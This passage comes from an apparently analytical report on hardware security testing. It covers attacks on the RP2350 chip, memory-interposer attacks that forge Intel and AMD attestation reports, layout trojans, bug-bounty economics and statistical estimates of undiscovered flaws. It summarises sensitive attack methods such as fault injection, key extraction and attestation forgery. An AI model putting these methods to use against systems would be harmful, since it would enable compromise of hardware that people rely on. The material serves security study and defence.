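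The security company IOActive read the memory cells directly. Its team removed the layers above the cells and scanned the cells with an ion beam, which made those holding a 1 look brighter than those holding a 0 (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, 2025). Ion-beam instruments cost several hundred thousand dollars, but university laboratories rent them out for around $200 an hour, or about $400 to $600 with a trained operator. The team estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on test chips, then one to two days for each target. At $600 an hour, two eight-hour days would cost $9,600, less than half the prize.

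Each bright or dark spot represents two neighbouring cells and is bright if either holds a 1. If one cell of the pair is blank, the spot reveals the other's value. As a workaround, Raspberry Pi suggests storing every bit of a secret as 01 or 10, because the two pairs look the same. An attacker might still tell them apart by using the ion beam to cut and rejoin wires, so the company also recommends spreading a secret over a larger block of memory.

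The RP2350's permanent memory stores data in antifuses, tiny insulating layers that a high voltage breaks down to record a 1. Synopsys, which supplied the memory block, had advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical means. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, conclude that the industry's long-standing description of antifuses as high-security memory is untrue. They expect their extraction method to work on other antifuse memories too, but had tested only this one when Raspberry Pi announced the results.

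Raspberry Pi had also commissioned Hextree to test the chip outside the contest. The chip's detectors measure voltage at particular places, and Hextree found that a local electromagnetic pulse could cause a fault without setting them off. Two well-timed pulses stopped the chip from locking part of its permanent memory, which left the secret readable.

| Attacker | Method | Equipment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
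| Cullen | Cutting power to the permanent memory | Under $1,000 | New silicon |
| Muench | Brief dip in supply voltage | Inexpensive voltage equipment | A setting, later new silicon |
| Courdesses | Laser pulse | Under €1,000 | New silicon |
| IOActive | Ion-beam imaging | Rented, $200 to $600 an hour | A different storage pattern; no fix in silicon |
| Hextree (commissioned) | Two electromagnetic pulses | Electromagnetic pulse equipment | Settings, later new silicon |

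The rules offered one prize for the best attack, but Raspberry Pi paid all four winners $20,000 each. The contest also led the company to lower three estimates it had relied on when designing the chip: how well the glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults in a row, and how much a laser attack would cost.

#### Repairs and a second challenge

The results came out in January 2025, and a repaired version of the chip, A4, followed in July. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the engineers changed only the layers of wiring above the transistors, which also let them replace the start-up code. A4 fixes all the flaws in the table except the one IOActive used. By then Raspberry Pi had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350. It withdrew its remaining stock of the old chips, but those that customers already owned still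 had the flaws.

Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 prize with A4, this time for a practical side-channel attack. When the RP2350 starts, it can decrypt its own software using AES, a standard encryption method. AES is mathematically sound, but a chip running it may reveal the key through its power use. To guard against this, Raspberry Pi's version splits each sensitive value into random pieces and shuffles the order of operations.

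Nobody had won after almost six months. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* describes how the company then turned off the shuffling, so that attackers had to defeat only the splitting. The company also invited people to report partial progress. Its own tests could distinguish an all-zeros key from an all-ones key, but did not narrow the search for a real key by much. The final deadline was 31 October 2026, and the company does not appear to have announced a winner since.

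Six weeks before that deadline, another group, Ledger Donjon, had already read a secret from an A4 chip by a different method. Ledger Donjon is the research laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. Its paper *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how the laboratory recreated the first challenge on the repaired chip with the glitch detectors at their most sensitive. The laboratory photographed the faint light from working transistors to locate the register that controls debugging. It then used laser pulses at two nearby points to turn debugging back on, even though the owner's settings had permanently disabled it.

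The attack required about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. That is far more than the winners of the first challenge needed for their fault attacks, so the repairs may have made the chip more expensive to break. But Ledger used its existing laboratory and did not look for the cheapest method. The second challenge would not have revealed the weakness, because it covered only attacks on the encryption. If nobody won it, that is evidence about one component of the RP2350 but little evidence about the chip as a whole.

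### Tapping the memory of servers

In 2025, university researchers used cheap interposers to defeat the enclave technology in cloud servers, which server makers call confidential computing. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. With all three, the processor encrypts the protected data before sending it to the memory modules.

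The processors in these servers encrypt memory predictably. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same encrypted data appears both times. The original SGX, on personal computers, did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the method to protect up to a terabyte.

An attacker who can watch the memory traffic can therefore recognise data without decrypting it. The attacker first records the encrypted form of each of a small set of known values. When the processor signs something, it fetches several of those values in an order that depends on the secret key. By noting which ones it fetches, the attacker can reconstruct the key piece by piece.

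Three attacks became public within about a month:

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of interposer | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Extracted an SGX signing key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Extracted an SGX key used for attestation and forged AMD attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel key with which they could forge SGX and TDX reports |

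WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the traffic. The Hacker News reported on 1 October 2025 that the attack had recovered a signing key from SGX. Battering RAM, by researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium, the University of Birmingham and others, also interferes with the traffic. KU Leuven explains that Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, and that Battering RAM shows the underlying hardware is still exposed. De Meulemeester (2026), a member of the team, reports that the attack could read and change protected data on Intel servers. On AMD servers with the latest firmware, the team forged attestation reports and installed lasting back doors in protected virtual machines.

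TEE.fail, by the group behind WireTap, extended the listening attack to newer servers. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The TEE.fail group built its own for under $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and outdated measuring equipment from second-hand marketplaces. The equipment could monitor only one of a server's sixteen memory channels, so the group altered the operating system to place the target data on that channel. A remote hacker or a dishonest cloud employee might find it hard to both attach the equipment and alter the operating system, but a server's owner can do both. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

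#### What failed in attestation

An Intel server has one central key, and the reports for both SGX and TDX depend on it. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then approve their own signing keys and sign any report, on any computer, without an enclave.

In the hospital example, the cloud company could copy the expected hash into a forged report and add the hospital's fresh random value. The signature would lead back to Intel, and the hash would match. The hospital would then send its decryption key to an ordinary computer whose owner could read every image.

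The researchers also bypassed Nvidia's attestation, apparently without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. An AI program in a protected environment uses both a main processor and an AI chip, and a customer checks reports from both. Chuang and colleagues forged the main processor's report and paired it with a genuine report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer, which was not running the program. They could then run AI programs with no protection while the customer's checks succeeded.

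TEE.fail recovered signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature to stop hostile software on the same machine from seeing the encrypted data, but it did not stop an attacker with physical access from reading that data from the memory bus.

Chuang and colleagues then attacked services that rely on these guarantees. Some blockchain networks let anyone, anywhere, join with a computer that presents a valid attestation report. As in AI verification, the person who holds the hardware may want to cheat. On BuilderNet, which assembles transactions for the Ethereum cryptocurrency, a dishonest operator could have read confidential settings and traded ahead of other users without detection. On another network, Secret, the team extracted a key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key that protects every user's data.

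#### The makers' response

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, for the same reason. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave a similar answer to a report by members of the Battering RAM team.

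Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) on the memory attacks confirms that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use the technology because they do not want to trust the operator, and that its sellers have dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work.

A company can fix flaws that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model. AMD still released new firmware, with updates for some processors dated December 2025. The predictable encryption may not be fixable this way. Intel told the TEE.fail team that an update could not change the circuits that encrypt the memory, so the servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

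The team suggests that customers check where a server is, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Several blockchain services have begun to do this. It works when someone trustworthy runs the building, but an inspector could not assume that if the building belonged to the state under inspection.

The researchers chose the targets themselves and reported the flaws to the makers before publishing. None of these results came from a contest, so the servers' record in public competitions omits the cheapest known ways to forge their reports.

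### Malicious changes to a chip's layout

An attacker can also alter a chip before its owner receives it. The layout that designers send to the factory contains small gaps because the gates never fit together perfectly. Someone at the factory, or at a contractor that handles the files, could put a few extra gates in a gap and connect them to a nearby wire that carries a secret. The RTL source code would not change, so reading, simulating or scanning it would not reveal the addition.

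Designers can make it harder to add gates to a chip layout by closing the gaps and crowding the space around sensitive wires, so that an attacker has no room to place or connect them. In a community exercise, four defending teams with a total of 23 designers produced layouts meant to resist such changes, and three attackers then looked for room to make them. Every layout still had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The designers knew what kind of attack to expect and were working to prevent it, so commercial layouts, which engineers normally arrange for speed, size and power use, are probably easier to alter. Four teams are too few to estimate how often a well-funded defender would fail.

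In student contests in 2025 and 2026, entrants used AI tools to insert malicious changes into chip designs and to detect them. The University of Idaho announced that its team had won first place in a global AI challenge on chip design security. Like Hack@DAC, such contests are useful for comparing tools but provide little evidence of how the tools would handle changes unlike the ones in the contest.

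To find a change in a finished chip, an inspector could strip a sample layer by layer, photograph it and compare the pictures with the approved layout, using some of the equipment that IOActive used to extract a secret. This would destroy the sample, and the inspector would still have to assume that the remaining chips matched it.

### What physical possession changes

All five attacks on the original RP2350 required physical access to the chip. Keysight took this as a good sign because it suggests that the software has no obvious flaws. But if Raspberry Pi had run a remote bounty like FETT, the same people would probably have found nothing, and the company could have announced a clean result for a chip that some of them could break with less than $1,000 of equipment. The clean result for Morpheus likewise doesn't show whether it resists physical attacks.

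When attackers hold the chip, an attack can also take much less effort to repeat than to discover. Muench needed months to find a way in, but Keysight points out that someone could now build the voltage attacks into a modchip, a small add-on circuit that injects the fault automatically and typically costs under $100. Similarly, IOActive spent weeks preparing on test chips but would not have to repeat that work for each target. Contests measure the time to the first success, which matters less to the owner of many identical chips than the effort and money needed for each later attack.

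The damage from one successful attack depends on what the attacker extracts. A secret from one RP2350 may be useless against another. The key from one Intel server let Chuang and colleagues sign false reports for any number of computers, so getting such a key could be worthwhile even if an attacker ruined many servers in the process.

Flaws in manufactured chips also take longer to fix. FETT's design teams could send out patches while the bounty was still open, whereas Raspberry Pi took about six months to release a revised version of its one-dollar chip, even though the fix needed only a wiring change.

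## What bounties pay for, and whom they attract

Marius Muench spent months attacking the RP2350 with no guarantee of winning the $20,000 prize. Many people with the same skills would have taken paid work instead. Outsiders search only as much as they think a bounty justifies, so its results depend heavily on the size and terms of the reward.

### When a search is worth starting

Let p be the chance of finding a valid flaw and reporting it before anyone else, R the reward, and C the cost of the work, including equipment and income lost from other jobs. For someone who cares only about money, the search is worth starting if p × R is greater than C.

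Once the person has found a flaw, C is already spent and no longer affects the choice. They report it only if R is greater than V, the flaw's value to them if they keep it secret or sell it to another buyer.

In an example with invented numbers, a specialist's time is worth $150 an hour. Learning an unfamiliar secure processor would take 200 hours, searching it would take another 300, and equipment would cost $5,000, so the total cost C is $80,000. If the chance of success is one in five, a $100,000 reward is worth only $20,000 on average, and the specialist stays away. The reward would have to exceed $400,000 to make the search profitable on average. If the chip's maker supplied good documentation and a working test setup that cut the learning time to 50 hours, that threshold would fall to $287,500.

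Now suppose another buyer offers $600,000 for the same flaw. The search is then worth $120,000 on average to a specialist willing to sell, which is more than it costs. The specialist goes ahead with the search, but the chip's maker never learns the result.

Zrahia (2024), in *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*, notes that organisations buy vulnerabilities as products as well as eliminating them. Some sellers go through brokers, who pass the flaws on to customers. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a 2026 overview of this trade, describes a market in which national governments get a few complete attacks and local governments get many simpler tools. Google typically refuses to reward a flaw that the finder has also disclosed to a broker, so a finder usually has to choose between selling to a broker and claiming a bounty.

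The clearest public clue to prices at the top of this market is Apple's statement that the most sophisticated spyware attacks on iPhones, historically associated with state actors, cost millions of dollars to develop. Few buyers other than governments would have a use for a flaw that makes an AI chip sign false reports, so its price is hard to guess.

Defenders can also compete with these buyers without raising rewards. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a market model in which price alone does not decide who gets the flaws. In the model, paying for better search tools depletes attackers' stock of secret flaws more efficiently than raising rewards, because defenders then find the same flaws. HackerOne makes its money from bounty programs, but the reasoning fits the example above, where cutting the learning time did as much as adding $112,500 to the reward.

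### What an unclaimed reward shows

Economists have proposed using rewards to measure security. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) suggested that a software maker offer a low reward and raise it until somebody reports a flaw. If nobody has claimed the reward when it reaches $300,000, then C divided by p, the average cost of a success, is presumably above $300,000 for everyone who has considered trying. An unclaimed reward thus puts a lower bound on the cost of an attack, and a customer can compare the bounds for two products.

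Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, argued that this arrangement is an auction and used auction theory to improve it. Someone who has found a flaw would like to wait for the reward to rise, but another person may report the flaw first and collect the whole reward. This competition keeps the reward close to the real cost of finding the flaw. If only one person can break a particular chip, that person can safely wait, and the rising reward will make the chip look stronger than it is. This is a bigger problem for hardware than for websites, because fewer people are able to attack hardware.

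Other markets could also produce a measure of security. Böhme's *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* compares bug challenges with brokers, insurance against attacks, and exploit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out if a particular security failure occurs. The price of such a contract would reflect what traders think of a product's security. But a state that had secretly broken a chip would have good reason to stay out of the market, and the price would then not reflect what it knew.

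Real bounties seldom raise their rewards continuously, but Apple has done something similar. In 2025 it announced a $100,000 reward for completely bypassing Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that guards against malicious programs, without any action by the user. Apple had never received a report of such a bypass. It also offered $1 million for broad unauthorised access to its iCloud storage service, which nobody had demonstrated.

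The lower bound is valid only if capable people know about the reward, have access to the target and enough time to study it, and expect the company to pay. They must also have no better offer for the flaw. The original one-month deadline for the RP2350 prize probably gave them too little time.

Even if every condition holds, the bound describes the cost to people who might claim the reward. A state that wants to falsify its chips' reports may already employ engineers, who would not be tempted by the bounty, and own laboratories, so its extra cost could be much lower. It can also afford repeated attempts. In the example, five attempts would cost $400,000 and, if they were independent, have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. That is a minor expense for a government that wants to hide a large AI project.

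An unclaimed reward of $100,000 gives an inspector some assurance against attackers for whom $100,000 is a lot of money. To give any assurance against a state, the reward would have to approach what the state would pay.

### What the chip companies pay for

The bound also covers only the attacks that a company has agreed to reward. The table compares standing bounties, which have no closing date.

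| Company | Top award | What earns it | Attacks that require physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $100,000 | Critical hardware flaw | Nothing if the attacker must open the case |
| AMD | $30,000 | Critical hardware flaw in a listed product | Nothing if the attacker must open the case |
| Nvidia | $15,000 | Critical flaw in certain software tools | Nothing |
| Apple | $2 million, before bonuses | Remote attack that needs no action by the user | Up to $500,000 for breaking into a locked device |
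| Google | $1.5 million | Remote, lasting attack on a phone's Titan M security chip | Eligible, but the amount depends on the kind of attack |

Intel also excludes what it calls "Owner-Attacker & Physical Access Attacks", meaning attacks on firmware by someone who has the machine in hand. It generally accepts attacks by a malicious operating system, such as those that FETT's participants used against Sanctum. Attacks using the cheap memory interposers that let researchers forge Intel and AMD attestation reports would presumably earn nothing from either company, because an attacker has to open the server to fit one. The lower bound for an attack with no reward is zero, however long the bounty runs.

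Neither AMD nor Nvidia publicly offers bounties for hardware flaws in its data-centre AI chips, the most relevant chips here. AMD's list of eligible products includes server, laptop and desktop processors and a series of consumer graphics cards, but not Instinct, its line of data-centre AI chips. Nvidia's public bounty covers two software packages, one for writing programs that run on its chips and one for running such programs in isolated containers. A separate Nvidia scheme accepts reports on every product, including AI chips, but pays no bounties.

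Nvidia may pay for such flaws privately. Barlow (2025) reported in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* that the company also planned paid programmes for invited researchers, covering products and core parts of its AI technology. An inspector could learn from the results if Nvidia agreed to share them.

Apple and Google pay far more, and both reward some physical attacks. Titan M, the security chip in Google's Pixel phones, is the closest match in the table to the part of an AI chip that signs reports. In 2026 Google raised its top award from $1 million to $1.5 million, and raised its award for extracting data from a secure element (a chip that guards secrets such as keys) from $250,000 to $375,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. But the top award is for a remote attack. Apple's $500,000 is for breaking into a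 locked device, as a thief might. Both companies' chips are meant to protect the device's owner, while an AI verification chip has to withstand attacks by its owner.

Intel has sometimes offered more than it does now. In 2018 it offered up to $250,000 for side-channel flaws that originated in its hardware and that software could exploit. In 2021 it added a one-year bonus of up to $150,000 for flaws in some of its cheaper processors, after outsiders had published those chips' microcode (the internal instructions that control a processor) and a tool for reading it. Other researchers then had less to work out for themselves, which lowered C just as Intel was raising R.

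Standing bounties also start late in a product's life. Intel does not pay for flaws in unreleased products, so most of its hardware bounty applies to circuits it can no longer change, whereas FETT's designers could still revise theirs.

### Who takes part

Few specialists could live on the average bounty hunter's earnings. Apple has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, or roughly $44,000 each over about five years. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 people in one year, an average of about $24,000. Payouts vary widely, however, and several of Apple's individual awards were for $500,000.

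A single participant can also account for a large share of the reports. On one day in April, five of the ten most recent reports listed on Intel's bounty page came from one account. This sample is too small to prove much, and some of the reports may have been invalid, but it fits the results of FETT, where one person may have found six of the ten accepted flaws. The number of registered participants is a poor measure of how many are seriously searching.

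Google held four invitation-only hacking events in 2025, which produced more than 380 reports and about $2.9 million in rewards, roughly 17% of its total rewards for the year. The event on its cloud services paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 per report, while the other three averaged between $4,900 and $5,800. A company can apparently get a good share of its yearly results by gathering suitable people for a few days, although Google also chose the targets and may have chosen rewarding ones.

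Participants usually find the easy flaws first. Each later flaw takes more work to find for the same reward, so people move to newer targets. HackerOne's model likewise suggests that bounties work best on less mature software. A chip that has been on sale for years may attract few searchers even if its bounty is still open.

#### Why hardware attracts fewer people

Intigriti, which hosts the Intel, AMD and Nvidia bounty programmes, has more than 125,000 members, but no public figure shows how many can analyse a processor. Intel's early record suggests the number is small. By the time Intel opened its bounty to everyone in 2018, it had paid $93,000 in awards averaging $5,000, according to SecurityBrief UK. That is about 19 awards, though only invited researchers could take part until then.

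The bounty later became Intel's main source of outside reports. ITPro's *Intel expands its bug bounty program with Project Circuit Breaker* says that 97 of the 113 flaws that outsiders found in Intel products in 2021 came through the program. These included flaws in software and firmware, so the figure does not show how many people were studying the circuits.

With Project Circuit Breaker, Intel tried to increase the supply of specialists by combining training with hacking contests and early access to products. According to Tech Newsday's *Intel Launches Bug Bounty Expansion For Elite Hackers*, 20 researchers received computers for the first event, and the project's events paid up to four times the normal bounties. Unlike the standing bounty, the first event included some physical attacks.

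Intel lent people machines and taught them how the machines work, taking on costs that a bounty normally leaves to the researcher. Both Intel and AMD expect participants in their standing programmes to buy their own hardware. The expense is small for a laptop but not for a server, especially if the experiment may ruin it.

The learning time is often the larger cost. FETT's participants averaged about 22 hours each, roughly a tenth of the 200 hours that the specialist in the example needs before starting to search. An organiser could avoid this problem by paying for time instead of only for success, as Raspberry Pi did when it commissioned Hextree. In the example, a $400,000 contract would buy five full attempts, whether or not they succeeded. A prize of the same size would give the specialist no clear reason to begin, and if nobody claimed it, the organiser would not know whether anyone had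 tried.

#### Vetting and secrecy

Eligibility rules exclude some of the most knowledgeable people. Intel bars anyone who has worked for it in the past six months, even as a contractor, along with their close relatives and households. People employed elsewhere need written permission if they report on their employer's behalf. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Google all exclude people in countries under US sanctions, and Google no longer pays anyone in Russia. Such rules are a normal way for companies to obey the law and avoid conflicts of interest. But many of the engineers whom a rival state might employ cannot claim the reward, so an unclaimed reward doesn't show whether they have found a flaw.

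Secrecy deters university researchers, who may care more about publishing a paper than about $30,000. Nvidia forbids participants to disclose a flaw without written permission, even in its unpaid scheme. AMD applies its embargo even to reports it has rejected. A researcher who signs up could therefore go unpaid and still be unable to publish.

SC Media's *AMD faces backlash over denied bug bounty and changed disclosure rules* describes a researcher who found a way to run code on other people's computers through AMD's automatic updater. AMD reportedly kept the flaw under embargo for 124 days and refused to pay a $10,000 bounty because its rules exclude attacks that involve intercepting network traffic. One dispute does not show how AMD treats most researchers, but those who hear of it may think they are less likely to be paid, which has the same effect as lowering the reward.

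### The flood of AI-written reports

AI models have made reports very cheap to produce. If a report costs $1 to generate and a valid one earns $500, sending reports is profitable as long as more than one in 500 succeeds. Each failed report costs the sender only $1, but the recipient still has to read it.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, saw this happen. In a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, listed his attempts to stop careless reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026 the project decided to end its bounty, which shut down completely on 1 February, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality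 Chaos* (2026).

In March curl went back to receiving reports through HackerOne, apparently without the rewards, and worthless submissions stopped being a problem. The number of reports doubled again, yet the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. Stenberg called the new situation "high quality chaos" in *curl up 2026 summary*. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, which would be a record.

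Ending curl's bounty payments may have removed the motive for careless reports. But AI tools were improving in the same months, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Curl's case is still evidence that people will report real flaws without payment, at least in software that well known.

Good reports still take time to check. At a confirmation rate of 15% or 16%, maintainers examine more than six reports for each real vulnerability. Stenberg told curl's mailing list that the project received seven reports in one week in April and confirmed one. Many of the unconfirmed reports that spring described ordinary bugs with no effect on security, or unclear documentation.

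Larger organisations have had the same trouble. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped accepting reports in 2026. That autumn, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Keverenge (2026) adds in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had warned of the surge in March, and that some reports described bugs the AI had made up.

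Some companies now ask for proof that a machine can check. Apple has built "target flags" into its operating systems, hidden markers that an attacker can capture only by gaining a certain level of control. Google wants short Chrome reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the flaw. AMD pays nothing without a working demonstration on a current product. For hardware, requiring a demonstration is a strong filter against chatbot-generated reports, because a chatbot cannot produce a voltage glitch on a chip its user does not own. It also excludes honest people who suspect a flaw but cannot afford to demonstrate it.

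Google cut its basic reward for a memory flaw in Chrome to $500, and researchers complained that some Chrome rewards were a tenth of their former size. At the same time, it raised rewards for Titan M and said it was prioritizing the kinds of flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. Despite the cuts, Google expected to pay out more in 2026 than in 2025.

The effect on chips depends on who has the source code. A scan of OpenTitan's RTL cost $146, so with a $100,000 reward, scanning would be profitable even if only one scan in 680 led to a valid claim. Intel, AMD and Nvidia keep their RTL secret, so most bounty hunters can't scan it. The companies' own engineers can, and so could a state that had stolen the code.

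As searching for flaws gets cheaper, an unclaimed reward also goes out of date as evidence that a design is secure. If the cost of a search falls by nine-tenths, a reward that was too small to attract anyone last year may be ample this year. An inspector who relied on an unclaimed reward would need to know that it was still on offer and that capable people had tried again with the newest tools.

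## What can be inferred from the number of flaws found

After an attack exercise, the organisers can count the participants, the hours they worked and the flaws they found. Someone deciding whether to rely on the chip needs to know how many flaws remain. Statistics can help estimate that number, but only if the organisers collected the right data.

### Hours per flaw

FETT's participants worked more than 13,000 hours, about 22 hours each, and found ten valid flaws. That is an average of more than 1,300 hours per flaw.

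The average of 1,300 hours per flaw is misleading if Malcolm Stagg found six of the ten flaws, as Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top* suggests. His hours are not public, but if he worked full time from August until the bounty closed in October, about 450 hours, he would have spent 75 hours per flaw. The other participants together would have spent more than 3,000 hours per flaw. A customer who took 1,300 hours as typical would then overestimate the time a very good attacker needs by a factor of 17.

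An average over past flaws also does not give the cost of the next one, because people tend to find the easy flaws first.

The figure is also from 2020, before AI agents could do much of the searching for flaws. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) describes how two bug hunters built an AI agent that found 126 flaws in five months. Thacker estimates that a skilled hacker can now spend hundreds on AI usage to earn thousands in bounties. The 126 flaws were in online services, which are easier to probe than an unfamiliar processor, so the rate does not apply to hardware.

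### Estimating missed flaws from planted ones

Planted flaws make it possible to estimate how many native flaws a search has missed. If contestants find about half the planted flaws, they have presumably found about half the native ones too. In the 2018 Hack@DAC final they found 10 of 21 planted flaws, or 48%, and nine native flaws. The estimated number of native flaws in the design is therefore:

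9 ÷ (10/21) ≈ 19

By this estimate, contestants missed about ten flaws. One of these may already be known, since Dessouky and colleagues list a native error in the chip's clock that formal verification found and contestants did not.

The estimate is imprecise from chance alone because it rests on so few flaws. Contestants could plausibly have found 10 of the 21 planted flaws with a true detection rate anywhere between about 26% and 70%, and those rates imply between 13 and 35 native flaws. If every disputed flaw on the 2018 list is counted as found, contestants found 13 planted and 10 native flaws, and the estimate falls to 16 native flaws, including six they missed.

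The calculation works only if native flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. The native flaws may have been harder to find, because PULPissimo's own designers had missed them and the organisers had planted at least one very easy flaw, the misnamed constant that most teams spotted. But some planted flaws were unusually well hidden, such as the encryption key that was exposed only through the firmware's settings.

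The estimate of 19 native flaws depends heavily on the assumption that they were as easy to find as planted ones. Contestants found only 24% of the native flaws and missed about 29 if those flaws were half as easy to find, but found almost all of them if they were twice as easy. Sorting the flaws by type helps a little. Among flaws that spanned several modules, contestants found all five of the listed native ones but only 4 of the 11 planted ones. Separate estimates for these flaws and for flaws within one module add up to about 20 native flaws, close to the original 19, though each group is very small.

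An organiser could make planted flaws more realistic by putting back mistakes that the chip's engineers had made and later corrected. Those flaws would resemble the ones this team tends to make, but all of them would be flaws that somebody had already found.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Another method needs no planted flaws. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and it also works for flaws if two people search the same design separately. If the first person finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists, the estimated total *N* is:

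N = a × b ÷ m

Suppose two people search the same design for flaws. The first finds 12 and the second finds 10, including six of the first person's. The second person has found half of the first person's flaws, so those 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together they have found 16, leaving about four. If they had only two flaws in common, the estimated total would be 60, with about 40 still to find.

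The planted-flaw estimate uses the same calculation, with the organisers as the first searcher and the 21 flaws they planted counted as its finds. The contestants then found 19 flaws, 10 of which were planted. The formula gives a total of about 40 flaws, of which 21 were planted and an estimated 19 were native.

The 2018 data also allow a test of the method, because the number of planted flaws is known. According to the list in Dessouky and colleagues, contestants found 10 of them, formal verification found nine, and three were found by both. The formula gives 30 planted flaws, when there were really 21. It is too high because the contestants and the formal tool were good at finding different kinds of flaw, so their lists had little in common. (The engineers running the tool also knew the flaws in advance, so this was not a normal second search.)

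People who search in similar ways cause the opposite error. If they all check the obvious places first, their lists overlap a lot and the estimate is too low. This is the more likely error in a bounty, where participants often share tools and habits, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

To apply the method to FETT, an outsider would need a list of the flaws in each design and the name or code number of everyone who independently found each one, including those who reported it after someone else had. DARPA gives only the total number of flaws, which is ten. Few similar flaws would probably remain if several other participants had also found Stagg's four Sanctum flaws, but there would probably be many more if nobody else had found any of them.

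Bounties are a poor way to learn how many people found each flaw. Most pay only the first person to report a flaw, so later finders have little reason to report it. FETT's design teams also patched some flaws during the event, so nobody could find them again on the updated processor. An organiser who wanted to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered could pay a small fee for duplicate reports and keep the original version open to attack.

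For more than two searches, statisticians estimate the number of unseen items from how many appeared exactly once and exactly twice. In Mjolnir's five scans of the same Caliptra firmware, 16 of the 25 reported issues appeared once and at most six appeared twice (the other three appeared every time). The estimate is then at least:

(4/5) × 16² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 17

If the reported issues were real, more scans with the same model would probably find at least 17 others. The estimate excludes any that this model could never find.

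### When nobody succeeds

Neither method helps when attackers find nothing, as happened with Morpheus. A clean result can still put an upper limit on each attacker's chance of success. Suppose *n* attackers work independently and each has the same chance *p* of breaking in. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is large, such a result would be very unlikely. Setting the chance of a clean result at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest value that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

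p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attackers who tried and failed | Upper limit on each one's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 535 | 0.56% |

According to Harris and colleagues, 535 researchers tried to break Morpheus, which puts the upper limit on each one's chance of success at about 0.6%. New Atlas reports that 525 people attacked Morpheus and the other processors in total. The difference of ten hardly changes the limit, but the number of people who made a serious attempt matters a great deal. If only five did, and the other 530 looked at the web page and moved on to another target, each of the five could have had a chance of up to 45%.

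The attackers were not equally able either. If 534 of them had no chance of success and one had a 95% chance, the whole group would still fail one time in 20, so their failure does not rule out this possibility at 95% confidence. The result puts an upper limit on the average participant's chance of success but shows very little about the best participant, who is the attacker a chip's designers should worry about most.

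The attempts were also not fully independent, because everyone attacked the same database through the same web interface. If some feature of that interface blocked a whole family of attacks, hundreds of people could have failed for one reason unrelated to the processor.

A similar limit applies to hours of testing. If successful attacks come at random at a steady average rate and none occurs in *T* hours, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about three per *T* hours. Even if participants had spent all 13,000 of FETT's hours on Morpheus, they would have ruled out only rates above one success per 4,300 hours, a little over two years of one person's work. If they spent a tenth of the hours on it, they ruled out only rates above one success per 430 hours, or about 11 weeks of one person's work.

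By the same formula, reviewers who found all 21 planted flaws could still have up to a 13% chance of missing the next flaw of the same kind.

### How much a clean test says about the future

Engineers who build safety-critical software have long faced the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone can conclude about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no other information about the program, they calculated that the chance of its running for a further time *t* without failing is:

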